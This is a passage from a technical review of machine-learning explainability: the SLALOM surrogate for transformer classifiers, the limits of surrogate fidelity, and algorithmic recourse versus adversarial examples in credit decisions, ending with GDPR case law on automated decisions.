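Their alternative surrogate copies the averaging step. In the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), each token t has a value v(t), the log odds it produces on its own, and an importance s(t), which sets its weight against the other tokens:

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily overruled it.

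One can fit a small SLALOM by hand. Suppose "great" alone scores 2, "dull" alone scores −1, and the two together score 1.25. A one-word text puts all the weight on that word, so the words' values are 2 and −1. In the pair, the weight α of "great" must satisfy 2α − (1 − α) = 1.25, so α = 0.75. "Great" therefore has three times the weight of "dull", and its importance is higher by log 3, about 1.1. One line of the paper's proof reverses the sign of this difference. Adding the same constant to every importance doesn't change the weights, so the method fixes the sum of the importances, for instance at zero.

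For a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes V single-token queries and V − 1 pairs. If two tokens have the same value, their pair gives no information about the weights, so the analyst pairs one of them with a third token. Like the theorems on concepts, this result guarantees identifiability, here for any network that computes a non-constant SLALOM. Leemann and colleagues checked this by training transformers on data that followed a known SLALOM and fitting the surrogate to the results. The recovered scores had a mean squared error below 0.02 for every network tested.

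The hand method is unstable on real networks, since it divides by the difference between two values, which may be tiny. The paper offers two practical routines:

- **SLALOM-eff** runs the model on random pairs of words from the text, typically 5,000 of them, and adjusts both sets of scores by gradient descent. Very short inputs make this fast.
- **SLALOM-fidel** deletes up to five random tokens from the full text, as LIME does, and alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances and the best importances for fixed values. It is slower but stays closer to the text in question.

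SLALOM's output is a weighted average of token scores, so it always lies between the lowest and highest score. If "not" and "bad" each score below zero, no choice of importances can make "not bad" positive. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores individual tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses.

To compare SLALOM with other attributions, they also combine its two scores into one. They let each token fade out gradually and take the derivative of the output, which is exactly

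αᵢ (v(tᵢ) − F).

The paper then ranks tokens by v(tᵢ) exp(s(tᵢ)), which is proportional to αᵢ v(tᵢ). It drops F because F is the same for every token, but F is multiplied by αᵢ, which varies between tokens, so dropping it can change the ranking and even the sign. In a glowing review with a score of 2, a mildly positive word with a value of 1 pulls the average down, so its exact derivative is negative, while the paper's "linearised" score is positive. The two rankings agree when F is close to zero. For a confident prediction, the linearised score better describes the evidence a word carries than the effect of removing it.

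### How well SLALOM predicts the model

Leemann and colleagues fitted SLALOM and a linear model to the transformers' outputs on new texts from the ten-word dataset. The table gives the mean squared error in log odds, multiplied by 100.

| Network | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 26.3 | 7.3 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 44.6 | 18.8 |
| DistilBERT, 1 layer | 28.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 20.3 | 16.9 |
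| GPT-2, 12 layers | 25.7 | 20.3 |

SLALOM fits better in every case, but for GPT-2 the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. The linear model's errors may also be less serious than they look. The word weights and frequencies in this dataset imply that the true log odds have a variance of about 5.6, so an error of 0.263 is small unless BERT's outputs vary much less than that. An additive surrogate can apparently approximate a model fairly well on ordinary texts, even though it fails badly on repeated words.

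The tests on real film and restaurant reviews used networks with two or six layers and 31 to 124 million parameters. After removing up to ten random tokens from a review, the team compared the predicted change in output with the actual one. SLALOM-fidel's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Part of this lead may arise because SLALOM-fidel is fitted to texts with deleted tokens and LRP is not. The version of LRP also matters. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) traces much of LRP's error to the softmax step. On one dataset, bypassing that step raised the correlation between LRP's scores and the effects of removing single words from 0.22 to 0.52. This supports the view that single scores go wrong at the softmax step, but it also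 suggests that a stronger version of LRP was available for the comparison.

The deletion and insertion tests check only how a method ranks the words, and SLALOM-fidel, which gave the best predictions, lost that advantage here. In the insertion test on film reviews, where lower is better, SLALOM-fidel and SHAP tied at 0.032, ahead of LRP at 0.041 and LIME at 0.094. In the deletion test on restaurant reviews, where higher is better, SHAP scored 0.854, SLALOM-eff 0.801 and SLALOM-fidel 0.687.

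SLALOM is faster than the other surrogates. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a six-layer model took 2.0 seconds with SLALOM-eff, 3.8 with SLALOM-fidel, 3.9 with LIME and 11.6 with SHAP. LRP and gradient methods needed 0.02 seconds or less, but they require access to the network's internals.

Leemann and colleagues also tested SLALOM more concretely, in a case study of a BERT film-review classifier. SLALOM's scores were strongly negative for harmless words such as "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". With four small edits to a review classified as positive, including the insertion of some of these words, they changed the classification to negative without really changing what the review said, which confirmed the weakness the scores had suggested.

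Leemann and colleagues also tested SLALOM on BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, and on Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter model without the standard attention mechanism. They measured how well its scores predicted which words people had marked as relevant, where 0.5 is chance. SLALOM's importance scores reached 0.712 on BLOOM but only 0.437 on Mamba, where its value scores reached 0.615. This test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like non-linearities, advise against it for models that capture a linear relationship, and say that general-purpose methods may be preferable when the type of model is unknown.

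### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data

The ten-word experiment also shows a limit of fidelity as a standard. The labels came from a sum of word weights, but the transformers learned something closer to an average. SLALOM misdescribes the data because it describes the transformers better than a linear model does. Fitting a linear model directly to the labels would have been a better way to learn how the words determine them.

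Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, reports the same problem with real data. A neural network explained 87% of the variation in people's medical insurance costs, and a linear model trained on the same task explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions explained 92% of their variation but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The size of that drop is puzzling. If the three figures for actual costs come from the same data, the algebra of least squares implies that a simple linear correction would raise the network from 87% to about 98%, which seems implausible for insurance costs.

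The paper's results on Californian house prices are easier to accept. Eshbaugh trained the models on districts with middling incomes and tested them there and in the richest tenth. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in both, even though it predicted prices much worse than the network did in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

Fidelity is still useful when the question is about the model. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) checked it before interpreting anything. They trained six transformers to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two traits, "expression" and "conventions" (grammar, usage and mechanics). They then tried to reproduce the transformers' scores from 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Linear models on six predefined groups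 of features reproduced only 33% to 57% of the variation in those scores. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reproduced 81% to 95% on essays it had not seen. After this check, they applied SHAP to the forest.

Without that check, they might have interpreted the weights of a surrogate that missed half of the transformers' behaviour. After the check, they found that the two traits shared 75% to 90% of their twenty most important features. Features matching the marking guide made up 90% to 95% of the leading features' importance for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the grammar measures were crude and one researcher decided which features matched the guide.

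Hemenway and Wolfe stress that SHAP explains the forest directly and the transformer only indirectly. Their fidelity figures come from other pupils' essays, not from altered versions of the same essay. If good writers tend to use both longer sentences and better arguments, the forest can predict the transformer's score from sentence length even when the transformer responds to the arguments. Changing one feature of an essay at a time and scoring it again would show which feature affects the transformer's score.

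## Telling a rejected applicant what to change

An attribution can show the rejected applicant that debt lowered her score, but not how much of it to pay off or whether that will get her the loan. Recourse methods propose a specific change. Most of them take only the model into account, although people make the final decision in many institutions. Leemann and colleagues examine this mismatch in a 2024 paper in the proceedings of the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence.

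In their setting, a model f scores the application x, and a panel of experts sees both the application and the score before making the decision y(x) = g(x, f(x)). The panel usually agrees with the model, which was trained on the panel's past decisions, but the experts may have information that the model lacks. They can judge any single case but can't state their thresholds in advance, because the features interact too much. Leemann and colleagues treat the experts' decisions as the true labels, so a label records whether the panel accepts the applicant, which is not quite the same as whether the applicant can repay.

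### One search for advice and for attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers and recourse methods solve versions of the same problem:

minimise d₁(x, x′) + λ d₂(f(x′), t).

Here x′ is the altered application, t is the desired output, d₁ measures the size of the change, d₂ measures how far the model's output is from t, and λ sets the balance between d₁ and d₂.

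Suppose the applicant's score is 0.4 below the cutoff. Paying off 4,000 euros of debt would raise it by 0.4. Opening two more savings accounts would raise it by the same amount, because past borrowers with several accounts happened to repay more often. She could open the accounts in an afternoon, but paying off the debt would take a year, so a search for the easiest change recommends the accounts. She opens them and the network now approves her, but the experts reject her again because her debt and income are the same.

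Leemann and colleagues separate the two kinds of advice with three definitions:

- An **adversarial example** is close to the original input and changes the model's output, and the new output disagrees with the true label.
- **Recourse** is close to the original input and changes the model's output, whatever the true label.
- **Non-adversarial recourse** is close to the original input and changes the model's output, and the new output agrees with the true label.

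Every adversarial example therefore counts as recourse, and the savings accounts are adversarial even though nobody meant to deceive the bank. The third definition compares the model with the experts only after the change. If the experts would have approved the original application, any small change that flips the network's decision qualifies, even though the experts' decision stays the same. The definition therefore matches the stated aim, which is to change both decisions, only when the network was right to reject the applicant.

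### Where advice ends and deception begins

Researchers disagree about what distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change that would have altered it. They described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name" and attributed the difference to the distance function. Attacks tend to make tiny changes to many variables, whereas a person can only use advice about a few. They recommended measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical variation, which favours changing only a few features.

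In their law school data, the recommended change depended heavily on this choice. For a student with a predicted first-year grade below average, they searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was to raise the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which no student could have, and the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. After they scaled each feature by its spread, the answer became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. This approach requires knowing only how the features vary and which combinations are realistic, but it would not exclude the savings accounts, which are a small, realistic change to one feature.

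Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by requiring that adversarial examples be misclassified. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because one could still ask which change would alter its output. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets approved by declaring two more pets than she owns.

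Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning, since people understand "income" but not the value of a single pixel. Freiesleben replies that attackers also work with meaningful features, for instance by asking experts which ones are irrelevant to the decision and changing those. The misclassification criterion, which counts an input as adversarial only if the model labels it wrongly, seems to fit both the pet and the savings account examples. But it requires knowing the true label of an application that doesn't exist yet. Experts may disagree about that label, and for an unrealistic input there may be no right answer.

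König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that good advice must improve the person's real situation, and that the model's approval should follow from that improvement. One of their test cases is a job application in which the model uses signs of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their method advises the applicant to get a degree or gain experience. Wherever gaming was possible and worthwhile, the other methods gamed the model and almost never improved the applicant's real qualification. Advice that leads to improvement also takes more effort to follow.

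Such advice requires knowing what causes what. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, point out that observational data alone cannot identify the causal relations among the features, so the bank would need experiments or assumptions. Leemann and colleagues settle for the panel's verdict, which a bank can obtain. But experts can be wrong too. If they are also impressed by GitHub activity, advice to produce more of it counts as non-adversarial even though following it makes the applicant no better at the job.

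### The designer's choices

A bank can influence the advice through the model, the cost function and the search algorithm. A model that always agreed with the experts could not produce adversarial recourse. Perfect agreement is unattainable, but a more accurate model should leave fewer disagreements for the search to find. Training can also make the model less sensitive to small changes.

The cost function can steer the search away from features the experts ignore. Leemann and colleagues derive suitable weights for a linear model. Suppose the score has a coefficient of 1 for repaid debt and 0.5 for the number of accounts, both in standard units. If the cost of a change (δ₁, δ₂) is s₁δ₁² + s₂δ₂², each component of the lowest-cost change that reaches the cutoff is proportional to that feature's coefficient divided by its weight. With equal weights, the advised direction is (1, 0.5), the same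 as the coefficients.

Now suppose the probability that a feature matters to the experts is 0.9 for debt and 0.1 for accounts. The recommended weight is the coefficient's size divided by this probability, which gives 1/0.9 = 1.11 for debt and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for accounts. The advised direction becomes

(1/1.11, 0.5/5) = (0.9, 0.1).

The coefficients cancel, and the advice follows the probabilities.

If the score must rise by 1, equal weights give the advice (0.80, 0.40) and the new weights give (0.95, 0.11). If the experts look only at debt and want a full unit repaid, both pieces of advice fall short, but the second is much closer.

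These weights maximise the expected share of the change that goes into relevant features, relative to the change's ordinary (Euclidean) length. Other measures of length lead to different advice. If length is the sum of the absolute changes, the best advice is to change only the feature most likely to matter, here (1, 0). If it is the largest single change, the best advice is (0.67, 0.67), which ignores the probabilities. So whether the weights are optimal depends on how length is measured, and the theorem does not establish which measure suits an applicant.

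Another difficulty is that the method estimates the probabilities from the model's own coefficients, treating a large coefficient as a sign that the feature matters. This works if, as the theorem assumes, the coefficients of irrelevant features differ from zero only by noise. If the number of accounts has a large coefficient for some other reason, the method will recommend with some confidence that the applicant open more accounts.

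The search algorithm matters because many methods stop as soon as they cross the model's boundary. Leemann and colleagues therefore measure what happens if the applicant makes her total change 10% larger with each retry. If she was first told to save 1,000 euros, she saves 1,100 after one retry and about 1,610 after five. In the debt example, the applicant convinces the experts after three retries with the equal weights and after one with the new weights.

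### Tests with simulated experts

The experiments use four datasets: law school admissions, German consumer credit, American home equity loans (HELOC) and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants in Florida). The team compared three recourse methods with three attacks (C&W, PGD and DeepFool). The recourse methods were SCFE (the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed), DiCE (which generates several different suggestions) and AR (which searches a list of permitted actions).

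Real experts were not available to judge thousands of altered applications, so the team simulated a panel of them. The panel gave each application the majority label of the five most similar people in a reserved part of the data. It compared people on only some of the features, for example 5 of 19 in the German credit data. The team then trained small neural networks on the panel's decisions, using all the features.

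DiCE and PGD usually produced the largest share of non-adversarial recourse. C&W and DeepFool were designed as attacks, but they also often did better than SCFE. On COMPAS, C&W's changes convinced the panel every time without a retry. So an algorithm's original purpose is a poor guide to the advice it gives on tabular data.

The attacks may have done better because they generally made larger changes than SCFE and AR, not because they found better directions. SCFE and AR look for the smallest change that works, and a larger change is more likely to carry an applicant past the experts' boundary as well. The retries multiply the original change, so a method that starts with a larger change keeps its advantage. Comparing the methods using changes of equal size would separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

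The cost weights had small effects. On the admissions data, the differences between cost functions were not statistically significant. The weights derived for Euclidean length usually ranked best, with exceptions for C&W on the German credit and HELOC data.

Changes to the model made a clearer difference. Leemann and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the training labels and then fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, yet the advice became more adversarial across datasets and methods. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately altered inputs, helped substantially on the admissions data and less on the others. The researchers conclude that the model often matters more than the cost function. That seems plausible, but corrupting a quarter of the labels is a much more drastic change than reweighting the costs.

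A nearest-neighbour vote is also an easy panel to satisfy. It applies the same features to everyone and considers nothing outside the form, whereas the main reason to use human experts is that they can notice unusual circumstances. It never uses the model's score, although the formula y(x) = g(x, f(x)) gives the experts access to it, so the experiments can't show whether a high score sways real experts. It also ignores repeat applications, while a human expert might be suspicious of an applicant who returns for the fifth time with slightly more savings. On COMPAS, the panel's features include age, which defendants can't choose to change. The results show how well advice transfers from one classifier to another that uses fewer features, but its transfer to people remains untested.

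### Advice that stops working

Even a bank without human experts can give advice that fails. Kasneci has co-written three papers on this problem, each about a different cause.

The bank may have to retrain its model because customers ask it to delete their data. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, looked for the deletions that would do the most damage. Their greedy algorithm tries deleting each person in turn, keeps the deletion that invalidates the most advice, refits the model and repeats. On the admissions and HELOC data, removing five people was enough to invalidate up to 95% of the advice from a linear model. A model that approximates a very wide neural network needed about nine deletions. (The paper's abstract gives an even lower figure of two.)

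For a linear model, the shift in the coefficients after deleting person i is

(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where X contains everyone's features, rᵢ is the error of the model's prediction for that person and hᵢ measures how unusual the person's features are. The most disruptive people are therefore unusual and poorly predicted. Five of them can't move a model trained on thousands of people very far. They probably don't need to, because low-cost advice ends so close to the cutoff that a slight shift can undo most of it at once.

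Random deletions did much less harm than this worst case. Leaving the most influential people out of the training data from the start lowered the failure rate by up to six percentage points. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) instead search for advice that still works after the worst deletions, with guarantees for linear models and some non-linear ones.

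People also carry out advice imprecisely. Someone told to raise her salary by 500 dollars may get a raise of 505 or 499.95. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, model this as random, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. For logistic regression, advice that aims for a score s above the cutoff then fails with probability

1 − Φ(s / (σ‖∇f‖)),

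where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the score. If s = 0, the advice ends exactly at the cutoff and fails half the time, however small the noise. If σ‖∇f‖ = 1, a failure rate of 10% requires a margin of 1.28.

Their method, PROBE, lets the applicant choose an acceptable failure rate and then looks for small changes that meet it. The table shows results for logistic regression on data from 150,000 borrowers, with PROBE's failure rate limited to 35%. ROAR and ARAR are earlier methods that guard against worst cases. Cost is the sum of the changes, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

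| Method | Failure rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 47% | 0.29 |
| Search of Wachter and colleagues | 45% | 0.49 |
| PROBE | 24% | 0.60 |
| ARAR | 35% | 1.27 |
| ROAR | 0% | 1.74 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that PROBE recommends smaller changes than the worst-case methods and is more robust. But for logistic regression, ROAR is clearly more robust, though its changes are nearly three times as large. PROBE has a greater advantage for neural networks, where on the same data it found working advice for every applicant, while ROAR and ARAR found it for only 6%. The tests use a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's range, so real applicants who carefully follow advice that includes a margin may fail less often than the tests suggest.

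The remaining cause is that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) used two credit datasets to generate advice from one model and check it against others of similar accuracy. They compared two methods that seek the smallest change with their own, which keeps the advice close to the profiles of real people. Their method's advice also worked for the other models more often in almost every comparison, but it required larger changes. They prove that the increase in size is at most 100% given a perfect model of what real applicants look like, and expect it to be higher in practice.

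One applicant in the appendix shows why the smallest change can be fragile. The applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with three payments and more than 90 days late with four. AR recommended reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late to two and increasing the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. The other small-change method recommended having −0.13 property loans. Pawelczyk and colleagues' method recommended having no late payments and a slightly higher income.

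An expert would dismiss the advice to pay late more often, and another model may well reject an applicant who followed it. Leemann and colleagues therefore suggest keeping recourse close to real data to avoid adversarial advice, but they did not test this.

### What European law requires

Leemann and colleagues base their setting on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. They infer that human oversight is essential, but the article allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A bank may therefore let a model decide alone under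 certain conditions, and advice computed from the model would then be based on the actual decision-maker.

Conversely, a loan decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a woman's complaint against SCHUFA, Kasneci's former employer, whose score had led a lender to refuse her a loan (case C-634/21). The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This could apply to the panel that Leemann and colleagues describe, since they assume that it usually adjusts the score only slightly. Agreement with the model would not be enough to show that the panel draws strongly on the score, because experts who examine each file may reach the same conclusion independently.

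The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Leemann and colleagues interpret broadly as a right to recourse. The Court partly supported this reading in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

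That comes close to a counterfactual explanation, but it concerns a past result and does not guarantee that a new application will succeed. Advice designed to convince experts may even be less suitable for this purpose. Suppose the network would have approved the applicant if she had repaid 4,000 euros, but the bank tells her to repay 6,000 because its experts are stricter. She would need both figures, because the higher one is better advice and the lower one describes the automated assessment more faithfully.
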